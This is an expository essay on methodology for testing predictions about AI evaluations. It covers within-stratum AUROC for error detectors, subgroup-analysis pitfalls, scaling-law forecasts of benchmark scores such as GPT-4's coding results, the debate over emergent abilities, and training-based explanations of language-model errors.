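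Cross terms can produce a high AUROC by themselves. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. If every answer to the easy question gets a certainty score of 1 and every answer to the hard one gets 0, the AUROC for picking out correct answers is 0.9. Within each question, all ten answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

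Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used this distinction to test what a published probe detects. The probe read a model's activations after the first four tokens (pieces of words) of its reasoning and predicted whether the model would solve a math problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. If the activations reflect how well a particular attempt is going, the probe should still work among attempts at the same problem. If they reflect only how hard the problem is, its AUROC there should drop to 0.5. Bulut rebuilt the probe on public data containing 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, and it reached 0.849 overall. Within problems, it averaged 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527) across the 22 that had enough successes and failures to compare. An exploratory check later found a small signal within problems, mostly in three of them. Before extracting the activations, Bulut froze the protocol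 in amendments committed to a code repository, which is now public but remains under the author's control.

Pooling can also make a good detector look useless. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes a measure for spotting unfamiliar objects in images. The measure is about 10 points higher for small objects than for large ones, and 2 points higher for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones of the same size. The AUROC is 0.92 within each size but can fall to 0.46 when the sizes are pooled, because familiar small objects score above unfamiliar large ones.

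The theory team's claim is about true and false answers to the same kind of question. The team should therefore compare each false answer with true answers from the same stratum, and should specify this comparison in its plan.

### Rules for comparing strata

Before running the detector, the team should define its strata from something it already knows, such as the topic of each question, and write down which stratum should show the effect. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a protocol for reviewing medical trials, checks whether investigators specified the subgroup and the direction of the effect in advance. It also checks whether the subgroup depends on anything that happened after patients were assigned to a treatment, because the treatment may then affect who belongs to it. A stratum of "questions the model answered confidently" has the same flaw if the experiment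 changes the model's confidence. Strata based on other models' results are safer. For example, OpenAI used smaller models to sort coding problems by difficulty before forecasting GPT-4's scores.

Finding a significant effect in one stratum but not in another doesn't show that the strata differ, though researchers often conclude that it does. Andrew Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most people consider very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most people ignore. The two results lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

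*p value variability and subgroup testing* calculates how often this mistake can arise. Suppose an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that is the same size in men and women, and the researchers then analyze men and women separately. Each half of the sample has about a 50 percent chance of reaching significance, so about half the time exactly one will. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, give a hypothetical trial in which a drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.73 in older patients and 0.71 in younger ones. Only the result for older patients is significant, because there are more of them. The test of the difference between the two age groups gives p = 0.89.

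To test whether two independent strata differ, researchers divide the difference between the estimates by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the estimates. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on ordinary mistakes and 0.60 on misconceptions, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first is significantly above 0.5, but the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.11, so there is little evidence that the strata differ. If both strata share the same true answers, the estimates are not independent. Researchers can then resample the questions many times and recompute both AUROCs each time, as Darshan and colleagues did.

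Differences between strata usually take a lot of data to detect. With two equal strata, the estimated difference has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the true difference is also half as large as the average effect, a study needs 16 times the sample to detect it as reliably, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. A prediction that the effect vanishes in one stratum takes less data to test. If the effect in the other stratum is d, the average is d/2 and the difference is d, which makes up for the doubled standard error. If the effect reverses from d to −d, the average is zero, and only the comparison between strata can reveal the effect.

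When a theory predicts that an effect will vanish in one stratum, a nonsignificant result there is weak evidence for the prediction unless the confidence interval is narrow. Small strata can also make a prediction too easy to fulfill. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on two small language models that got only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions right. With so few correct answers, the 95 percent intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. The preregistered prediction was that the AUROC of a simple word-overlap score would fall within the interval of at least one of the more elaborate detectors on at least half of the models. It did so on both, but the wide intervals made this more likely and the test less severe.

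Testing more strata raises the chance of a false positive. One correction, Holm's method, compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* recommends limiting the number of subgroups and reporting how many false positives to expect. It also notes a trend toward accepting p-values up to 0.10 for interactions, because these tests often miss real differences. Either 0.05 or 0.10 is defensible if the plan names it. A derived prediction usually needs only a few strata, so the correction reduces its power only slightly.

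The plan should also specify how the effect is measured. If a prompt raises accuracy from 20 to 40 percent on hard questions and from 40 to 80 percent on easy ones, it doubles accuracy in both strata, but the gain in percentage points is twice as large on the easy questions.

### Strata built from the detector's own score

Suppose a detector assigns each answer a random number between 0 and 1. Its overall AUROC is 0.5. A researcher sorts the false answers into "visible" errors, which scored above 0.5, and "hidden" errors, which scored below it. Against all the true answers, the AUROC is 0.75 for the visible errors and 0.25 for the hidden ones. The gap will be highly significant in a large sample and will replicate, but it would appear under any theory of hidden errors because the researcher sorted the errors by the detector's own scores.

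Real cases are harder to spot because the stratum and the score may have different names. Darshan and colleagues called errors "Ghost" when more than half of the sampled answers agreed and "Flickering" otherwise, then scored both groups by disagreement. Agreement and the score had a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00. The AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 higher for Flickering errors in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but Darshan and colleagues note that this gap is partly mechanical and do not treat it as independent evidence.

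They then kept the groups fixed and changed the score. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when the score measured differences in the wording of the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when it measured differences in meaning. These scores still came from the same sampled responses as the groups, so for LLaDA they also drew 18 responses to each of 150 questions, using half to assign the groups and the other half to compute the scores. Clear gaps remained on two of the three question sets, but on the third, the gap in the meaning-based score averaged only 0.019. Some of the original gap was therefore real, but much of it came from the way the groups were built. The same check would be useful for self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that a leading disagreement-based detector did no better than guessing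 on these errors.

Arithmetic can also guarantee a failure. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that a detector which gives one score per question must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among answers to the same question. Bulut describes a case in which the score for each attempt is the success rate of the *other* attempts at the same problem. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets 3/7 and each failure gets 4/7, so every failure outranks every success and the AUROC within the problem is exactly 0.

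### A retrieval study with question types fixed in advance

*More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026) compares two ways of retrieving text for a question. Both start from the same ranking of passages by relevance and have the same limit on how much text they can return. The flat method takes passages in ranked order until it reaches the limit. The relational method takes some highly ranked passages, then fills the remaining space with passages linked to them. A method succeeds on a question only if it retrieves all the evidence listed for that question in the benchmark, HotpotQA.

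HotpotQA labels its questions by type. Answering a bridge question requires using information from one passage to find another. One such question asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the planned release of the album *Apple*. One passage identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another identifies Malfunkshun as a band he had sung in. A comparison question, such as which of two bands formed first, requires the same kind of fact about two subjects. Nguy specified these types as strata in advance. Nguy also specified in advance that a gain would count only if the lower end of its interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, exceeded 0.03.

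| Questions | Number | Improved | Harmed | Gain (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,405 | 1,952 | 192 | 0.238 (0.227 to 0.249) | Win |
| Bridge | 5,918 | 1,789 | 91 | 0.287 (0.274 to 0.300) | Win |
| Comparison | 1,487 | 163 | 101 | 0.042 (0.020 to 0.063) | Inconclusive |
| "Expanding" | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.300 (0.000 to 0.600) | Inconclusive |

The gain is the number of questions improved minus the number harmed, divided by the total. For comparison questions, the unadjusted interval excluded zero, which would count as a success by the usual standard. But the adjusted lower bound was 0.018, below the margin, so Nguy reported the result as inconclusive. The "expanding" questions, from a separate split based on the network of links, had the largest gain in the table, but there were only ten of them.

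Nguy also tested the difference between the strata directly. The gain was 0.245 lower on comparison questions than on bridge questions, with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 3.57 × 10⁻⁶⁸. This test was needed because a win in one stratum and an inconclusive result in another don't establish a difference.

Nguy also reports a gain of 0.544 on 3,562 questions where the links were known to lead to the required evidence. Selecting questions this way favors a method that follows links, much as in the circular cases above. Nguy labels the result a diagnostic and warns against presenting it as the main result.

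The study fixed its strata in advance but did not derive the result from a theory. Nguy suggests afterwards that following links helps when the second passage doesn't rank highly on its own, and calls this conjecture "plausible, not proven." Bridge and comparison questions also differ in other ways, so a sharper test would sort the bridge questions by how many words the second passage shares with the question, which anyone can count before retrieval. If the conjecture is right, the gain should be large when the overlap is small and close to zero when the overlap is large.

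Outsiders can check only part of the record. Nguy froze the strata, margin and decision rules "before the result was finalized", which is a weaker safeguard than freezing them before anyone saw the data. Nguy also names no public registry. An independent verifier recomputed the results from a sealed package, but readers cannot rerun the retrieval because Nguy withholds details of the method, which is related to a pending patent application.

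### Subgroups found by search

Researchers can also start from a model's errors and look for a subgroup that explains them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and then labeled the test images for drains. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who are untreated and in the most danger.

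Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognized subgroups hidden stratification. They predicted the direction of the drain result only after the audit had suggested it, and they measured it on the same test set. The explanation is persuasive because a drain is easy to see and the gap is large. A smaller gap would need to be confirmed on fresh data, because chance alone can produce one. If a detector had a true AUROC of 0.80 in each of twenty subgroups, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the worst estimate would average about 0.71.

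They also tried two other ways of finding subgroups. In the first, experts list and label the important subgroups beforehand, which is closest to a derived prediction but misses any subgroup the experts don't think of. In the second, an algorithm clusters the images by the model's internal features and looks for clusters with many errors. Clustering worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17 percent of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

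Researchers are still working on both problems. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the patient records available to developers don't always correspond to clinically important failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) attributes a weakness of clustering to training, which encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. These differences may cause errors without producing a visible cluster, so a researcher who suspects one of them has to measure it separately and predict which images the model will get wrong.

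## Forecasts of model scores made before training or release

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers try to forecast its performance first. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. Forecasting a model's score before training it is a risky test of the curve, because the forecast is a specific number and the curve can't have been fitted to that model's results.

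The most dependable scaling laws concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Average loss falls smoothly as developers train with more compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Benchmark scores matter more to most people but are harder to forecast.

### GPT-4's coding score

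The best-known forecast of a benchmark score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's loss from the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted those losses with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

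OpenAI then forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that smaller models approximately followed a power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

Here E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as pass rates fall. Suppose it equals 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 14 percent. If k were 0.1, a model with a thousand times the compute would bring it down to 1, or a typical pass rate of about 37 percent. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its constants.)

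The formula fails when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets by the smaller models' results. It fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began.

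The report plots the result for only the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4's score is very close to the forecast. OpenAI writes that the forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report does not give the size of this miss or explain it.

The forecasts did not cover GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0 percent. They also excluded problems that small models never solved, which gave no trend to extend. Surprises were most likely on these problems, because a larger model might suddenly start solving them. OpenAI hypothesized that the power law holds for every problem in the benchmark, but its method could not test this on the hardest ones.

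Outsiders can check very little about OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. OpenAI names no registry and did not publish the dated forecasts, so readers have to trust the company about when it made them. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI chose which of the six buckets to plot before or after seeing all the results. Nobody outside the company can refit the curve, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute, and the plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

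OpenAI says it registered the forecasts, but it based them on the assumption that a regularity in small models would continue, not on a deeper theory. The success supports that assumption for models trained by OpenAI's methods, over another factor of a thousand in compute. But without a theory of why pass rates follow a power law, a forecaster can't say when they will stop doing so. In the same report, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 did better, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

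OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs began, and hoped others would do the same. Marin, an open model-building project, has since registered forecasts of loss. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, which describes Marin's Delphi models, a registered forecast came within 0.2 percent of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run. The Delphi models are public, so outsiders can repeat the fit, which they can't do for GPT-4.

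Marin later registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a larger model with 129 billion parameters, and the finished model's loss was lower, as Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. A lower loss than expected is good for the model's users, but it is still a prediction error and should count against the scaling law as much as an equally large miss in the other direction.

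### Predicting a hard task from easier ones

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, and most public model families contain only three to five sizes. Pooling the families is difficult because some perform much better than others with the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to pool families despite these differences, using 77 public models from 21 families.

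Their method rests on three equations. In the first, a model's score on each standard benchmark is a weighted sum of a few underlying capabilities. In the second, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that differs between model families. In the third, the score on a more complex task depends on the same capabilities through an S-shaped curve that all families share. Three capabilities accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and the first alone for nearly 80 percent.

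Ruan and colleagues first tested the method on existing models, fitting the curve to weaker ones and forecasting the scores of stronger ones. This left them some choices, such as where to divide the two groups. On arithmetic tasks, their usual compute cutoff put so many near-perfect models into the fitting set that the forecast was trivial, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of the usual compute. The change was sensible, but they made it after looking at the data. To check that such choices had not overfitted the curves to current models, they registered the fitted formulas in the first version of the paper, in May 2024, and committed to testing them on new models four months later.

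The formulas are specific enough for anyone to use. The one for answering questions in Persian multiplies a model's scores on eight standard benchmarks by fixed weights, adds the products, subtracts 7.98 and puts the result through the S-shaped curve. A model that scored 50 percent on all eight benchmarks should get about 5 percent of the Persian questions right, and one that scored 80 percent should get about 56 percent.

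By September 1, 2024, developers had released another 20 models that Ruan and colleagues could test, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than most models in the original fit. The registered formulas forecast the new models' scores accurately on four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, and did better than forecasts from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues described the formula for grade-school math problems without step-by-step reasoning as "a bit off", but it was still more accurate than the forecast from compute.

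Ruan and colleagues' registration is much easier to check than OpenAI's, but it has two weaknesses. They published formulas without saying how large an error would count as failure, so they had to decide afterwards that "a bit off" was acceptable. They also corrected an error in July 2024, which slightly changed some results, so anyone checking the forecasts should use the formulas from May.

Ruan and colleagues' formulas predict how a new model will do on one task from its scores on the standard benchmarks, so they can be applied only once the model exists. OpenAI, by contrast, forecast the score of a model that had not finished training.

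### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

The four tasks in that test came from a debate about sudden improvement. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is true of dangerous abilities, developers may get no warning of them.

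Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. Since loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability, p, must rise smoothly too. But many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two measures look like this:

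| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

At p = 0.2, the model would get about 3 answers in 10,000 right. It would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions for OpenAI's GPT-3 family. First, counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the same output should show steady improvement with model size rather than a jump. Second, with many more test questions, small models should score above zero. Third, as answers get longer, the share of correct answers should shrink by a roughly constant factor with each extra token, while the number of wrong tokens should grow roughly in proportion to length. All three predictions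 held when they had four sizes of model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers.

These predictions could have failed. If the probability of a correct token had jumped at some model size, counting wrong tokens would not have removed the jump. The prediction about length is the most demanding of the three, because it specifies how fast the scores should fall. It held only approximately, as one would expect, because it assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. For instance, a mistake in carrying a digit can make the next digit wrong too.

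Schaeffer and colleagues also made two predictions about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The first was that claimed jumps would cluster under a few all-or-nothing measures. More than 92 percent appeared under just two, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The second was that the jumps would disappear under a continuous measure. This held for Google's LaMDA models when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

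The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their doubts began when they noticed that jumps seemed to appear only under such measures, and Quanta Magazine gives a similar account. The theory was therefore partly fitted to a pattern they already knew about. The figure also needs to be compared with how often researchers used those two measures, because if they used them for most tasks, most jumps would appear under them anyway. The paper does not mention registering any of its predictions.

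### Replies to the mirage argument

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, criticizes scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. If a model says 4237 + 5487 is 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A model can thus improve steadily by this measure while remaining useless at addition. The survey also criticizes the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps in BIG-Bench. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the result would fall below the threshold for a jump, though most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 percent a jump.

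Other researchers found jumps in performance that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models at many points during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once loss fell below a certain threshold, both in accuracy and in two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. A forecaster whose models all had loss above the threshold would have had no trend to extend.

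*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments that trained models to do addition from different random starting points. The models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, although the researchers scored each answer by a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token. In such a case, a forecast of the average score could be accurate and still describe hardly any of the models. A forecast of the chance that a model ends up in the better cluster would be more useful.

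Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later reported in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that switching to a continuous measure does not make multiple-choice scores predictable, because the scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 3 percent and the most likely wrong option 2 percent, while a larger model gives them 6 and 7 percent. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher has to forecast the probability of each wrong option too.

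On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to about 40 percent. Using the Brier score did not restore the strong correlation.

The original argument explains some jumps well, especially on tasks with long exact answers. In those cases it also improves forecasting, since someone who can measure p in small models can calculate when the score will rise sharply. But the argument assumes that p rises smoothly on the task. A smooth average loss over a large body of text doesn't guarantee this, and Du and colleagues found exams on which p didn't rise smoothly.

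### How well forecasts hold up

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had forecast scores from loss. Scores on only 18 (39 percent) closely fit the expected straight line after a simple transformation. On each of the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

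Some of the 61 percent of tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho counted as irregular may still be predictable. They included S-shaped rises because these are hard to extrapolate, but Ruan and colleagues forecast several such curves successfully. A more serious problem is that the trends changed easily with the experimental setup. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one set of training data looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. A scaling law that holds in one laboratory may therefore fail in another, so forecasters should register the details of the setup along with the formula.

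In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) developed a way to forecast large models' scores on benchmarks where small models score close to zero. They gave models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and varied how much of the solution they revealed. With enough help, even small models solved some problems, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. They fitted a single formula relating accuracy to both, then set the help to zero to forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark.

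One forecast used Marin's Delphi models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. It predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 percent on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three math and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

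These tests used models that already existed and were not registered forecasts. The main analysis also left out cases in which every model in a family scored above zero without hints, where an ordinary scaling law would have had more usable data. The next step would be to publish a forecast for a model still in training.

A neural network can also forecast scores without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one trained on the past scores and losses of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Like the search team's statistic in the first section, the network may be very useful, but its success does not support any particular explanation of why models improve.

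Improvements in training can also make a forecast obsolete. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On difficult math problems, more new models than expected exceeded the curve, because developers had found ways to score higher with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues tested only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so the stable results show that the curves last for some months but don't show that they extend to much larger models.

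Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that forecasting is difficult partly because small models are poorly tuned. They trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law for loss. With 256 combinations, they found a clear law that correctly predicted the loss of somewhat larger models.

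Extending the law much further was still risky. Small errors grew with distance, and the estimate of the lowest loss a model could ever reach varied widely from one sample of runs to another. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two model designs that differ in where they put the normalization layer. The fitted curves implied that the trailing design would eventually overtake the other if each had its own lowest possible loss, but not if both shared the same one. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, so a team that hadn't committed to one in advance could pick whichever forecast it preferred.

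*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind had not been tried on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming. Those tasks are closer to the abilities that developers and governments now worry about than are the school science questions and reading tests behind much of the evidence above.

### Scoring the forecasters

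In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, proposes testing how well developers can predict their own models' behaviour, which he calls a prediction evaluation. A regulator would write new tests on the same kind of task as those the developer had already run, but with more varied inputs. It would describe the new tests to the developer in detail but prevent the developer from running them. The developer would predict whether the model would succeed at each task, and the regulator would compare the predictions with the results.

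If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the model's release. Chan reasons that a company that cannot predict the result of the next test probably cannot predict what its model will do for millions of users. The developer must register a prediction but need not derive it from a theory, though Chan suggests that the regulator could also judge the developer's reasoning.

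That would help with one problem Chan identifies. Regulators may want to punish underestimates of a dangerous ability more than overestimates, but developers could then protect themselves by always predicting that the model will succeed. Another problem is the choice of baseline, since always predicting failure will look accurate if the model fails most of the tasks. Comparing developers with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, as Chan suggests, would deal with this better than comparing them with a coin flip.

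Chan is unsure whether the exercise would be worth the effort. A regulator could run more tests instead of using predictions. It may also be that nobody can predict such results well, in which case scoring each developer's predictions would reveal little about which developers to trust.

In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which AIMS held at Stanford from September 1 to November 30, 2026, teams submitted programs that predict whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly. The organizers had already recorded the answers but never released them. They ran each program on up to 1,000 of these answers and calculated a separate Brier score for each AI system. Lower scores are better, and a program that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

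That baseline is easy to beat. If a system gets 90 percent of its questions right, a program that predicts 0.9 for every question scores 0.09. A program would have to score below 0.09 to show that it has learned which questions are hard for that system.

Teams received a score after each submission and could revise their programs for three months, so they could adapt somewhat to the hidden data. Drawing a fresh sample of answers each time makes this harder. The teams with the ten best programs must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Outsiders will then be able to see whether the winners relied on a theory of what makes questions hard or on patterns in past results. The organizers scheduled their analysis to begin on December 1.

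## Errors predicted from how language models are trained

An accurate forecast of a model's score does not identify which questions the model will get wrong. Some researchers have tried to predict these errors from how language models are trained. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned informally that models would do worse on uncommon tasks and on questions with improbable answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that certain models must make false statements at a rate tied to how many facts occur only once in their training text.

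### Why probability could matter when only one answer is right

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues argued that this training would still affect the model when people use it for other tasks, such as decoding a cipher. They started from an assumption close to the theory team's in the first section, but applied it to tasks where each question has one correct answer and how often that answer occurs in ordinary text should not matter.

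By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how probable the output is as a piece of text. Only one message can produce a given line of cipher, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will also give some weight to messages that are nearly right, and the second factor can then determine which message it outputs.

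Suppose the correct message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it." The first factor might be 0.9 for this message and 0.05 for the version with "come" in place of "code". If the version with "come" is 100 times as probable in ordinary text, multiplying the two factors gives it a relative score of 5, compared with 0.9 for the correct message, so the model would give the wrong answer. These figures are invented, but McCoy and colleagues tested such sentences, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the correct sentence less often than the more probable one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". These results are good evidence for the argument because it predicted which wrong answer the models would give.

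They made three general predictions. Models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, because the training text contains more examples of the common tasks. They should do better when the correct answer is probable text. They should also sometimes do better when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker, because an improbable input matters only if the model needs to have met that particular input before, while the probability of the answer matters whenever the model is unsure.

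### Ciphers, acronyms and birthdays

A shift cipher moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3 percent with each of the 22 uncommon shifts, including 2 percent with a shift of 2.

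To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words to make the least probable versions. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
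|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Joining the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or applying a similar formula with no special use | 33% | 0% |
| Answer | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
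| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

The first two predictions did well, but the third is harder to judge. Input probability made no significant difference to GPT-4 on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and in two of four counting tests the models did slightly but significantly better on the improbable inputs. These results don't refute the prediction, because it was only that the effect would "sometimes" appear. The birthday task was a better test, because McCoy and colleagues chose it as a case where the effect should be large, since a model can't work out a birthday from a name and must have seen it in training.

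The prediction that the probability of the answer matters more than that of the input could also have failed. With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 bring each letter back to where it started. But decoding turns gibberish into English, and encoding does the reverse. If the probability of the input mattered more, encoding should have been easier. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21 percent.

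### Which rival explanations remain

Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lower accuracy on the rare tasks, since the rare cipher shift of 2 requires less counting than the common shifts of 3 and 13. General trouble with reverse order is also an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82 and 80 percent), and those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

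McCoy and colleagues also considered whether models fail at these tasks because they process text in tokens rather than letters. They asked both models to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99 percent right. In the counting task, bigger numbers are rarer and also harder to count to, so the researchers compared common numbers with less common ones just above and below them. The models still did much better on the common ones.

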